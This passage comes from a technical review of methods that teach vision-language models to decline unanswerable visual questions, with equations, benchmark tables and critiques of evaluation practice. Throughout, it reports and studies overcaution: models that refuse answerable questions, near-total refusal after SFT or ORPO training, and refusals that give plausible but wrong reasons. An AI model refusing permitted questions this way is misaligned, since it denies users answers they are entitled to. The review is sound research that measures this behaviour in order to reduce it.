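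3. **Margin loss.** This acts on the scores $v_A$ and $v_U$ that the model gives the two letters. With $s = 1$ for an answerable question and $-1$ for an unanswerable one, the loss is $\max(0,\ 1 - s(v_A - v_U))$.
4. **Consistency loss.** This compares how probable the target rationale and reply are after the correct letter and after the opposite one.
5. **Fusion.** At inference, the system averages the routing head's probability with the one implied by the two letter scores, then inserts the winning letter into the output.

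The flavour of the small yogurt is unreadable, so U is correct. If A scores 0.4 higher than U, the margin loss is 1.4. The loss reaches zero only when U scores 1 point higher than A, which corresponds to a 73% probability of choosing U over A.

For the consistency loss, let $N_r(b)$ and $N_a(b)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the target rationale and reply when the letter is $b$. With $y$ as the correct letter and $\bar{y}$ as the opposite,

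$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[N_r(\bar{y}) - N_r(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[N_a(\bar{y}) - N_a(y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \max(0,\ 0.1 - \Delta)$$

If the model is equally likely to write "I can see the cup but cannot make out the flavour" after either decision letter, the decision has no effect on that response, and the loss increases the difference between the two probabilities.

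The fused probability is

$$P(A) = \alpha\, P_{\text{head}}(A) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{letter}}(A)$$

and the model answers if this is at least 0.5. He and Chen chose $\alpha$ on the development questions, at 0.50 for the 3B model and 0.15 for the 7B. Suppose the head gives 0.3 and the letters 0.6. The 3B setting gives 0.45 and the model declines, while the 7B setting gives 0.555 and it answers.

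The weight for the 7B model is low because its routing head, used alone, made the right decision only 63.33% of the time. The head ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 91.84%, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its decisions.

Rep2Act first trains the routing head alone, then trains it together with *LoRA adapters*, small trainable matrices added to the frozen network. The training data are 1,226 questions from VAD-R, 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA and 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz. The labels indicate only whether the image contains the evidence needed to answer. Like the label-based reward, Rep2Act therefore trains a model to answer when the evidence is visible, even if the model can't recognise what it shows, such as the Fage brand.

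### Results on VAD-R

Rep2Act raised action accuracy from 56.67% to 86.33% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 59.33% to 88.67% in the 7B model. The 3B model declined 86.0% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13.3%, but it also declined 13.3% of the answerable ones, up from none.

Explicit judgment is a stronger baseline than direct answering. Prompting the untrained models for this judgment brought the 3B model to 74.7% and the 7B model to 83.4%, so prompting alone achieved most of the improvement for the larger model. Rep2Act also had the advantage of training on questions from the same pipeline as the test. With 300 test questions, the margin of error is about four points either way.

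The ablations for the 3B model show which parts mattered. All four versions keep the decision token and the routing head.

| Extra losses | Right decisions | Replies that match the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.00% | 95.67% |
| Margin loss | 78.33% | 89.00% |
| Consistency loss | 78.00% | 99.67% |
| Both | 86.33% | 99.33% |

The margin loss makes the model's choice of letter firmer, but when used alone it causes the model to contradict that letter in one in nine replies. Adding the consistency loss fixes this, and the two losses together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

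The decision token did not help by itself. Plain SFT on detailed explanations, with no letter, reached 77.67%, compared with 73.00% for the version with a letter and neither loss. The letter provides a single place in the output where a loss can act on the decision. The wording of the targets also mattered. After SFT on short replies such as "I cannot answer", the 3B model declined only 28.00% of unanswerable questions. Putting written reasoning before the short replies raised this to 73.33%.

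The best weights for the two losses are less certain. He and Chen's sweep over the weights includes the headline figure of 86.33%, so they apparently ran it on the test questions. Choosing the weights that way would inflate the result. The choice matters, since in one series raising the margin weight from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered accuracy from 82.33% to 75.67%.

Ordinary abilities barely changed. The 3B model's accuracy went from 86.04% to 85.85% on POPE, from 60.09% to 59.71% on GQA and from 79.56% to 79.25% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. The 7B model lost at most 0.64 points. These tests count a refusal as an error, so Rep2Act can't have added many needless refusals. However, He and Chen ran the tests with the routing head switched off and used only the letter scores.

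### Weak transfer to other tests

Rep2Act did much less for the 3B model on tests built in other ways. Action accuracy rose from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen also report the average of the two recalls, and together with the number of questions of each kind, this is enough to work out how often the model declined:

| Test | Unanswerable declined, before | Answerable declined, before | Unanswerable declined, after | Answerable declined, after |
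|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 13% | 0% | 86% | 13% |
| TUBench | 9% | 4% | 22% | 10% |
| UNK-VQA | 19% | 13% | 78% | 71% |

On TUBench, the trained model still answered most of the unanswerable questions. On UNK-VQA, it declined most questions, both answerable and unanswerable. The average of the two recalls rose only from 53.24% to 53.47% on UNK-VQA, and accuracy improved mainly because most of the questions are unanswerable. A model that always declined would have had an accuracy of 53.8%. He and Chen conclude that Rep2Act does not cause excessive refusal, which is true on POPE, GQA and TextVQA but not on UNK-VQA.

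They also emphasise that the 3B model beat GPT-4o on TUBench, with an F1 on unanswerable questions of 53.3% compared with 52.2%. Both scores are below the 65.4% that a model would get by calling every question unanswerable.

Rep2Act's fused score transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 92.98% on VAD-R but 57.19% on TUBench and 57.71% on UNK-VQA. If the later layers held a general signal for missing evidence, a classifier trained to read it should have worked better on tables, diagrams and edited photographs. The classifier may instead have learned features specific to VAD-R's small and hidden details, or a 3B model may have no usable signal for the harder material. Testing directions computed separately on each benchmark would help distinguish these explanations.

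### Right decisions with wrong reasons

LVLM-LP comes from *The First to Know* (2024). On VAD-R, its action accuracy was 81.33%, but its content accuracy was only 26.00%. *The First to Know* hypothesizes that the scores for the first token hold more information about the input than the scores for later tokens, because the model becomes more confident as it builds on its own words.

On VAD-R, LVLM-LP detects unanswerable questions about as well as Rep2Act. With the 7B model, its AUROC was 95.82%, compared with 93.82% for Rep2Act, and He and Chen's figures for decision accuracy differ by only one point between the two methods. LVLM-LP's weakness is in the explanation, which the frozen model has to write with no information from the classifier except that the question is unanswerable.

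VAD-R includes a question about an unreadable number on a blue billboard. LVLM-LP's explanation falsely stated that the image contains no such billboard. Prompting the untrained model to judge the evidence and then explain its verdict produced much the same false claim. Rep2Act's reply gave distance and focus as the reason the number could not be read.

The consistency loss can't explain that difference, because "there is no billboard" and "the billboard is too far away" are both consistent with the letter U. The model has to learn to give the correct reason from the written rationales in the training data, so its success depends on how accurate they are.

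### CLIP-UP and the match between image and question

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) builds on CLIP's image and text encoders, which are trained to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. LLaVA uses CLIP's features for patches of the image but not this similarity, which measures how well the image and text fit overall. Vardi and colleagues suggest that this omission is one reason such models miss mismatches between image and text.

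CLIP-UP supplies the measure in four steps:

1. A version of CLIP, fine-tuned to distinguish similar sentences with different meanings, encodes the image as $v_I$ and the question as $v_Q$.
2. Multiplying the two vectors element by element gives a *correlation vector*, $u = v_I \odot v_Q$. Its entries add up to the usual CLIP similarity, but the vector keeps more detail than that single number.
3. One trained linear layer converts $u$ into a vector of the kind the language model takes as input.
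4. The language model receives this vector along with the image and the question.

For multiple-choice questions, CLIP-UP joins each option to the question and makes one correlation vector for each combination. A correct option should match the image well, but no option should match well when the question is unanswerable. During training, the target for every unanswerable question is "I cannot answer."

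*CLIP-UP* reports these results on MM-UPD, with paired scoring in the last column:

| Model | Version | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Untrained | 66.3% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LoRA fine-tuning | 62.6% | 76.7% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP-UP with a constant signal | 56.8% | 75.2% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP-UP | 59.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% |
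| InternVL3-8B | Untrained | 86.3% | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | LoRA fine-tuning | 86.3% | 82.1% | 71.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | CLIP-UP | 84.1% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The most informative row is the constant-signal one, which replaces the correlation vectors with a fixed input. The added vector then carries no information about the image or the question, yet it still accounts for 40 of the 46 points that LLaVA gained on pairs. Most of the benefit apparently came from a learned cue that declining is allowed. That fits He and Chen's finding that models can distinguish many of these questions once something prompts them to, although MM-UPD's answer options also reveal some of the labels. With the ordinary version of CLIP, the paired score was 39.0%, worse than with no signal.

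Similarity is also a poor indicator of missing details. A question about the small yogurt's flavour matches a photograph of that yogurt well, whether or not the label is readable. On TUBench's photographs, InternVL3-8B with CLIP-UP declined only 27.2% of the unanswerable questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B declined 74.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 73.2% to 44.8%.

Training LLaVA's multiple-choice layer took only 699 pairs of questions and 23 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. The method adds about 15% to the time per token, but replies were short enough that a test run finished sooner. A variant that also feeds the signal into LoRA adapters raised the paired scores to 53.1% and 79.2%, but made replies slower.

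A simple rule adds the vector only to inputs that contain options labelled "A." and "B." or a question mark. This protects ordinary tasks, but the rule would also skip a prompt such as "Describe the writing on the birthday cake." Developers can also weaken the vector's effect without retraining by mixing it with random noise. For LLaVA, a mix with 70% of the original vector recovered 2.6 points of accuracy on answerable questions but lost 3.8 points on pairs.

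### Dr. No and steering inside the model

*Dr. No* uses a *sparse autoencoder* and needs no fine-tuning or second image encoder. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a hidden state as a sum of a few *features* from a set of 32,768. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden states, so adding that direction to a state strengthens the feature.

To find the relevant features, the method runs the model on 25,000 multiple-choice questions made from GQA, of which 20,000 are unanswerable. It keeps the questions that the model handles correctly, then picks three features that are more active when the model declines and three that are more active when it answers. With $v_{\text{dec}}$ and $v_{\text{ans}}$ as the sums of their directions, the hidden state $h$ at one layer becomes

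$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{dec}} - v_{\text{ans}}), \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $u$ measures how active the declining features already are. The gate $g$ strengthens the push when those features are active. With its settings $\tau$ and $T$, a typical unanswerable question gets 88% of the full push and a typical answerable one gets 12%. The change applies only while the model processes the prompt, and the model then generates its reply as usual.

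The results for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B show a modest gain:

| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable, right | UNK-VQA: unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Prompt that encourages declining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% | 46.8% |
| Cut-off on the answer's log-probability | 31.1% | 44.8% | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
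| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Dr. No with the prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% | 7.6% | 49.2% |

On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct refusals by 17 points and lowered correct answers by 6. Steering random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. But much cruder methods did almost as well. For example, adding a fixed bonus of 2 to the score of the "unanswerable" option gave a harmonic mean of 38.0%, although that bonus was the best of several tried on the test.

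On MM-UPD, Dr. No alone did worse than a simple confidence cut-off. It was weakest on questions where the correct option had been removed, getting 30.2% of pairs right compared with 41.3% for the cut-off. *Dr. No* attributes this to the features, which seem to respond to a mismatch between image, question and options. When the correct option is removed, the image and question still fit together and point to an answer that isn't listed.

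The best single feature separated the GQA questions with an AUROC of 99.8%. As with VAD-R, this result is weak evidence of performance on other tests. The method kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so the feature may track the model's choice of the "unanswerable" option as much as the evidence in the picture.

Steering added about 1% to running time and half a gigabyte of memory. It requires a sparse autoencoder trained for the model being steered. The best settings differed between tests, with a strength of 5 at layer 24 for UNK-VQA and 2 at layer 16 for MM-UPD. Both tests offered an explicit option to decline, so neither shows whether steering would make the model point out a missing birthday cake when answering directly.

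## Refusing questions the image does answer

Nearly every method that made models decline more unanswerable questions also made them decline some answerable ones. Some of these refusals do no harm, because the model would have answered wrongly. The rest are over-abstention, as when the person at the refrigerator is told "I cannot tell" even though the carrots are in view and the model could have named them. How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions that the picture can't answer, and in most tests the designers choose that share.

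### When unanswerable questions are rare

Suppose a model has an abstention recall $R$ of 80% and a false abstention rate $F$ of 10%. If a share $\pi$ of all questions is unanswerable, the share of its refusals that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions.

| Share unanswerable | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Refusals that are right | Break-even penalty for an error |
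|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.1 |
| 29%, as in VizWiz | 232 | 71 | 77% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 6.1 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. On the balanced test, 89% of its refusals are right, but when one question in ten is unanswerable, more than half are wrong. The false abstention rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.1% for 89% of refusals to be right again.

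The last column again scores a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and an error as $-c$. It assumes that before training the model answered every question, and that it was right on the ones it now declines needlessly. Abstention training then raises the score only if $c > (1-\pi)F / (\pi R)$. If one question in fifty is unanswerable, a made-up answer must do about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

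Test results are easy to misread for this reason. When He and Chen tested the 3B version of Rep2Act on a set split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, 87% of its refusals were correct. If only one question in ten were unanswerable and the model's error rates on both kinds of question stayed the same, that figure would be 42%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which evaluates text-only models, randomly discards questions to make the two groups equal in size before reporting refusal precision. This is a fair way to compare models, but the reported precision applies only to users who ask unanswerable questions half the time.

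### Where needless refusals come from

Several faults in the training data can cause over-abstention, and each leaves a different trace.

| Fault | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Too many refusal targets | The model declines more of every kind of question, including easy ones |
| One fixed refusal phrase | The same sentence turns up whatever is missing, or when nothing is |
| Cues in the question's wording | The model still declines after the picture changes to one with the answer |
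| Noisy "unknown" labels | Needless refusals cluster around questions on which the labellers, or repeated samples, disagreed |

The first fault has the clearest evidence. When Liu, Lin and colleagues trained a model only on negative instructions, its accuracy on positive questions fell to 10%.

The case against a fixed phrase is weaker. If every refusal target starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce them without identifying what is missing. A target such as "the label faces the wall" is much harder to predict without using the image. But a stock phrase doesn't always lead to too many refusals. The 3B model that He and Chen fine-tuned on short stock replies declined too few unanswerable questions.

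Cues in a question's wording are the easiest to test for. If a model has learned that questions about flavour are unanswerable, it will refuse to answer them even when the label is in focus and facing the camera. Cues in the image, such as the blank cells in TUBench's tables, cause the same error.

Labels are often noisy even when people assign them. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) compares crowd workers' labels for 600 VizWiz questions with expert describers' replies. The experts answered 99 (43%) of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable. They also left 61 of the 370 "answerable" questions unanswered, when they didn't know the object they were asked to identify. The paper reports 52% agreement on answerability, but these counts imply 73%. The lower figure matches the share of questions that both groups answered.

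An expert's long reply may give useful information without fully answering the question, so some of the 99 labels could still be right. But a developer who turned all 230 into refusal targets would teach the model to refuse questions about many pictures that a careful person can read. Rep2Act's unanswerable training questions came largely from VizWiz.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two further problems with labels based on a model's own knowledge, though it studies text-only models. A *static conflict* arises when the model represents two questions similarly, but the target for one is an answer and the target for the other is "I don't know". A *dynamic conflict* arises when the model learns the answer to a question during training, but the target stays "I don't know" because the model had previously got it wrong. For example, a model that learned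 to recognise Fage yogurt from other training examples would still be trained to answer "I don't know" when asked to identify it.

### Near-total refusal after training

In October 2026, Suresh and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far of ways to make a vision-language model decline to answer. They used three open models (InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and MoHoBench, a benchmark made up entirely of unanswerable questions. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and tested it on 900 questions about 176 images that were not in the training data.

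Qwen3.5 labelled each reply as an attempted answer, a refusal citing evidence, a refusal citing safety or a refusal with no stated reason. A separate flag marked mixed replies, which partly refused and partly answered. The table gives the results for prompts that contained only the image and the question.

| Training | InternVL3-2B: declined | Mixed | InternVL3-8B: declined | Mixed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: declined | Mixed |
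|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.6% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 27.9% | 90.3% | 17.1% | 94.9% | 17.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 33.2% | 87.3% | 13.4% | 94.2% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% | 1.0% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 2.8% | 27.7% | 1.7% | 38.9% | 2.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ORPO brought all three models close to refusing every question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) did so only for Qwen, and SimPO changed little. SimPO's weak result probably reflects the settings more than the method, because in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on MoHoBench, SimPO brought the same Qwen model to near-total refusal.

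Of the 900 test questions, 305 ask for opinions or philosophical judgements. The untrained models declined between 1.3% and 6.2% of these. After SFT, Qwen attempted only 46 answers in the whole test, so it must have declined at least 85% of the opinion questions. MoHoBench counts these refusals as successes, but a user who asked what mood a painting conveys would probably call a refusal over-abstention.

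### Answers inside refusals

The mixed responses inflate the refusal rates. After ORPO, InternVL3-2B declined 755 questions and attempted 145, and 299 of its 900 replies were mixed. Even if all 145 attempted answers were mixed, at least 154 of the refusals were too. Clean refusals therefore made up between 51% and 67% of the replies, below the headline refusal rate of 83.9%.

Suresh and colleagues found that their main conclusions held when they left out the mixed responses. They don't explain why training produces so many. The model may learn to open with a refusal but then go on to answer as it did before this training. Adding an instruction to decline when evidence is lacking halved the share of mixed responses from the ORPO-trained InternVL3-2B, to 16.3%, but slightly raised the share from its SFT version, to 30.8%.

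Some mixed responses are harmless because the image supports the part they answer. A scorer therefore has to check that part against the image, which keyword matching can't do. In MM-AQA, for example, Madhusudhan and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it contained any phrase from a long list, whatever else it said.

### How far an instruction moves refusals

The untrained models also declined far more often when Suresh and colleagues added one of three instructions before or after the question. The *evidence* instruction was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The *safety* instruction was to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally. The *general* instruction read "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why."

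| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence, before the question | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence, after | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| Safety, before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety, after | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |
| General, before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

For the smallest model, the general instruction worked better than the one about evidence, even though it has nothing to do with what the image shows. The safety instruction nearly doubled the same model's refusals of harmless questions. Only 1.3% of its replies gave safety as the reason, while refusals that cited missing evidence rose from 8.6% to 16.0%. A model can apparently become more inclined to refuse for an unrelated reason and still cite missing evidence. Refusing happens to be correct on these questions,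 but on answerable ones the same inclination would produce false abstentions with plausible explanations.

Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model answered or declined on 13.7% to 23.6% of the questions. The overall refusal rate can change little even when many individual replies switch. When the safety instruction came first, it lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, because 6.3% of replies switched from answering to declining and 7.9% switched the other way.

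### Steering towards refusal

In the third part of the study, Suresh and colleagues changed the models' hidden states while they ran. For each untrained model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from questions it had declined and questions it had answered, matched by category. Adding a fixed amount of this direction at one layer raised refusals under all seven prompt conditions, but by much less than SFT or ORPO did. Without an added instruction, refusals rose by 8.0 points in InternVL3-2B, 4.4 in InternVL3-8B and 5.2 in Qwen. Neither a random direction nor one computed from shuffled labels reliably raised refusals. Evidence was the stated reason for 43% to 82% of the new refusals, depending on the model and the prompt.

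Unlike He and Chen's direction, which separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, this one separates two kinds of reply to unanswerable questions. It may therefore represent willingness to decline more than missing evidence. Steering the model along it could increase refusals of answerable questions as much as refusals of unanswerable ones, and checking this would require a test that includes answerable questions.

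### What 176 descriptions can show

Suresh and colleagues checked for needless refusals by asking each of their twelve trained models to "Explain what is in the image" for each of the 176 test images. No model ever refused. They also gave each model 650 questions from MMMU, a college-level test. Accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every confidence interval for the change included zero.

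A model that refused none of 176 requests could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.7% at 95% confidence, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of them ($0.983^{176} \approx 0.05$). The steered models refused none of 704 requests, but these were four similar requests for each of the same 176 images, so they aren't independent and the 0.4% limit for 704 independent requests doesn't apply.

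If the 1.7% limit on wrong refusals held for ordinary questions, it would be reassuring, because with a recall of 80% and one unanswerable question in ten, 84% of refusals would still be correct. But the control is weak because its request is so easy. A request to describe a picture has no premise that could be false, and a model that can't read a label can still describe the shelf. The request is also worded differently from the training questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every specific question would pass.

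MMMU is a harder test, but its multiple-choice format also differs from open questions about photographs. After SFT, Qwen missed 42 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 28 it had previously missed, a net loss of 14. Suresh and colleagues don't report whether the 42 were refusals or wrong choices. They acknowledge that neither control includes matched answerable questions, and they claim only to have found no sign of *indiscriminate* refusal.

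A harder control would give each unanswerable question an answerable twin, in one of two ways:

- **Same picture, similar question.** For a photograph of elephants by water, "Why have the elephants gathered here?" could have the twin "What are the elephants standing beside?"
- **Same question, similar picture.** "What flavour is the small yogurt?" goes with one photograph in which the label faces the wall and another in which it faces the camera.

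The first kind detects a model that has learned to decline because of the picture or the topic, and the second detects one that declines because of the wording. Both need borderline cases, such as a label that is small but readable, because a model trained to decline is most likely to go wrong on them. With a twin for each of the 900 questions, a false abstention rate of 10% would be measured to within about two percentage points. The model should also be tested on the same twins before it is trained to decline, to show which refusals replaced correct answers.

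*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses such pairs for models that edit pictures. Its benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, matches feasible requests with infeasible ones. Across eight models, being good at editing did not guarantee that a model would refuse the infeasible requests. VisTA-BAGEL, a model trained for the task, refused most of them, wrongly refused few feasible ones, and edited more accurately than before. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn both to carry out feasible requests and to refuse infeasible ones, though an impossible edit differs from an unreadable label.

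### Saying less instead of declining

A model can also become too cautious without refusing. If it stops mentioning anything doubtful, its descriptions contain fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones, and counting refusals won't reveal this change.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for this pattern in six methods that reduce hallucination while a model is running. They applied each to the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and compared the hallucination rate with the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.70 on another. The method with the lowest hallucination rate on the second benchmark, AFTER, also mentioned fewer of the objects present. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since two methods, CAAC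 and CEI, reduced hallucination on the first benchmark without mentioning fewer real objects.

The methods also did little to improve fine-grained perception of images. Accuracy rose by more than one point in only two of the 18 combinations of model and method, and it fell in most of the others.

None of these methods trains the model, so the results are only indirect evidence about training. But the training experiments with suitable measurements had similar results. Bunny's descriptions mentioned fewer real objects after mDPO, and IDK-Instructions made LLaVA-1.5 overlook more real objects on POPE. Neither experiment counted hedged statements such as "there may be a cup". After training a model to hallucinate less, a developer should measure how often it mentions plainly visible things and how often it hedges about them.

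### Changing the training data

The best-supported remedy is to train on matched answerable examples together with ordinary instruction data. Chandu and colleagues used both to improve abstention in LLaVA-1.5 without lowering its accuracy on VQAv2.

Preference pairs can also penalise needless refusals directly. InBoL and Visual-Idk both include such pairs, and in both, the preference stage recovered correct answers lost during SFT. But the training can overcorrect, as DPO on Visual-Idk did when it also removed most of the justified refusals. The balance between pairs that favour answering and pairs that favour refusing needs as much care as the ratio of answers to refusals in SFT.

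Another option is to change how much each refusal example counts. *GRAIT* (2025), a method from work on text-only models, bases the weights on gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient for training example $x$, $\bar g_U$ the average gradient for replying "I don't know" to questions the model can't answer, and $\bar g_K$ the average for giving that reply to questions it can. The weight is

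$$\omega(x) = \frac{e^{I(x)/\tau}}{\text{mean of } e^{I/\tau}}, \qquad I(x) = g(x) \cdot (\bar g_U - \bar g_K)$$

An example gets a high weight if learning from it helps the model decline unknown questions without teaching it to decline known ones. With $\tau = 1$, two examples that score 1 and −1 get weights of 1.76 and 0.24. The average weight stays at one, so the method shifts weight between refusal examples without reducing their total influence.

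Partial answers reduce the need to choose between answering and refusing. In their video experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues prevented most of the false abstentions by using hedged guesses instead of refusals as training targets for partly supported questions. The equivalent for still images would be to train the model to name the large yogurt and decline only to give the flavour of the small one. Scorers then have to count such a reply as an answer to one part of the question and a refusal of the other.

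### Setting a budget for lost answers

Developers can also reduce errors by adjusting the model's answers without changing the model itself. Zhang proposes ReFrain, a method for multiple-choice questions that display a "none of the above" option. It uses LVLM-LP's classifier to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's choice with "none of the above". Otherwise, it keeps the model's choice.

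On held-out images, ReFrain picks the highest threshold at which the system rejects no more than a set share of the model's correct answers. This step needs only answerable questions. Because the system can reject an answer but not change it, it can't introduce a new wrong choice or correct an existing one.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MM-UPD after training on answerable questions. The losses and corrections are out of 5,626 answerable questions.

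| Method | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
| ReFrain, budget of zero | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA adapters | 62 | 41 | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |

Using a classifier's default threshold can therefore lose many correct answers. If one question in ten were unanswerable, the default threshold would prevent about 38 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 48 correct ones. ReFrain with the 0.5% budget would prevent 19 and lose about one. The default is better only if the harm from an unsupported answer is more than about 2.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

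Meeting a budget on the held-out images does not guarantee meeting it on new ones. Zhang shows that, with a budget of zero and 183 groups of held-out images, a new group of the same kind has at most a 1 in 184 chance of containing any lost correct answers, but this bound may not apply to photographs from a different source. On 912 answerable questions about unfamiliar images, ReFrain lost no correct answers with either budget. With the 0.5% budget, it declined 66.1% of the unanswerable questions. A model fine-tuned on refusals declined 71.0% of them and corrected about as many answers as it lost, so fine-tuning did at least as well in that test.

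### Looking again before declining

A model with low confidence in its answer can also look for more evidence before declining to answer. In 2024, Srinivasan and colleagues built ReCoVERR to recover correct answers that a confidence threshold would withhold. In one example, BLIP-2 correctly answers that a floor has two colours of tile, but with low confidence. When asked what the colours are, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which supports the first answer.

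ReCoVERR works in five steps:

1. The vision-language model answers the question. If its confidence clears the threshold, the system gives that answer.
2. Otherwise, a language model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The floor has two tile colours". An object detector and a captioning model supply some first facts about the picture.
3. GPT-3.5 writes ten further questions about the image, and the vision-language model answers them. The system keeps only confident answers. With a risk limit of 20%, for example, the confidence has to be at least 80%.
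4. A language model estimates how probable the original statement is if a new fact is true and if it is false. The system treats the fact as relevant if the two estimates differ by at least 0.2.
5. If the relevant facts together make the statement at least 90% probable, the system gives the original answer. If not, it asks ten more questions, and it abstains after ten rounds.

The extra evidence can also expose an error. BLIP-2 guessed that a bus had the colours of the UK flag, but then answered with high confidence that the bus was yellow and blue, so ReCoVERR withheld the guess.

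Srinivasan and colleagues tested the system on A-OKVQA. The two BLIP models use calibrated confidence scores.

| Model | Risk limit | Threshold alone: coverage | Risk | ReCoVERR: coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 11.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 20% | 21.9% | 11.9% | 36.7% | 16.1% |
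| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |

Coverage rose by 8 to 20 points, but the error rate also rose in every row, and all three models exceeded the limit when it was set at 10%. The design requires the rescued answers to meet the limit by themselves, and they didn't. At the 20% limit, the figures imply that 22% of the rescued answers were wrong for BLIP-2, 26% for InstructBLIP and 33% for LLaVA-1.5. The overall error rates stayed within 20% only because they were below it when the threshold was used alone. Rescuing these answers is worthwhile if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, but not if it is four times as large.

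The follow-up questions weren't always responsible for the gain. For BLIP-2 at the 10% limit, the facts from the detector and the captions alone brought coverage to 23.4%. For LLaVA-1.5 they brought it only to 30.0%, and the rest of the gain came from the questions. Requiring confident evidence was essential, since accepting facts at 50% confidence instead of 80% raised BLIP-2's risk from 16.1% to 28.4%.

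ReCoVERR has a weakness on the questions that abstention training targets. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on ordinary questions with known answers and excluded ambiguous and underspecified ones. Most of its evidence comes from the same model that gave the first answer. If that model confidently reports blue icing on a cake that isn't in the image, it may also supply several consistent details about the icing, which the system would count as confirmation.

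Later systems that check answers in other ways face the same trade-off. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second agent that either approved an answer or replaced it with "I don't know". On the MMMU part of their benchmark, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-5 (2025) declined from 4.9% to 61.7% but, judging by their figures, GPT-5 also declined about a fifth of the answerable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) declined about half of the answerable questions. Letting the second agent request revisions over up to three rounds cut GPT-5's needless refusals to about a tenth of answerable questions and brought its accuracy on them back up from 53.6% to 59.1%. It also lowered GPT-5's correct refusals to 45.8% of unanswerable questions, and it barely helped Claude.

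*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tests models that reason at length before they reply, using images with the crucial regions hidden behind mosaics. The models re-examined both the image and their own reasoning more often than they did with intact images, but their ability to abstain was still limited. They also referred back to the image steadily less often as the reasoning went on, so most of the later checking was of their own words.

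## Missing images, new domains and free descriptions

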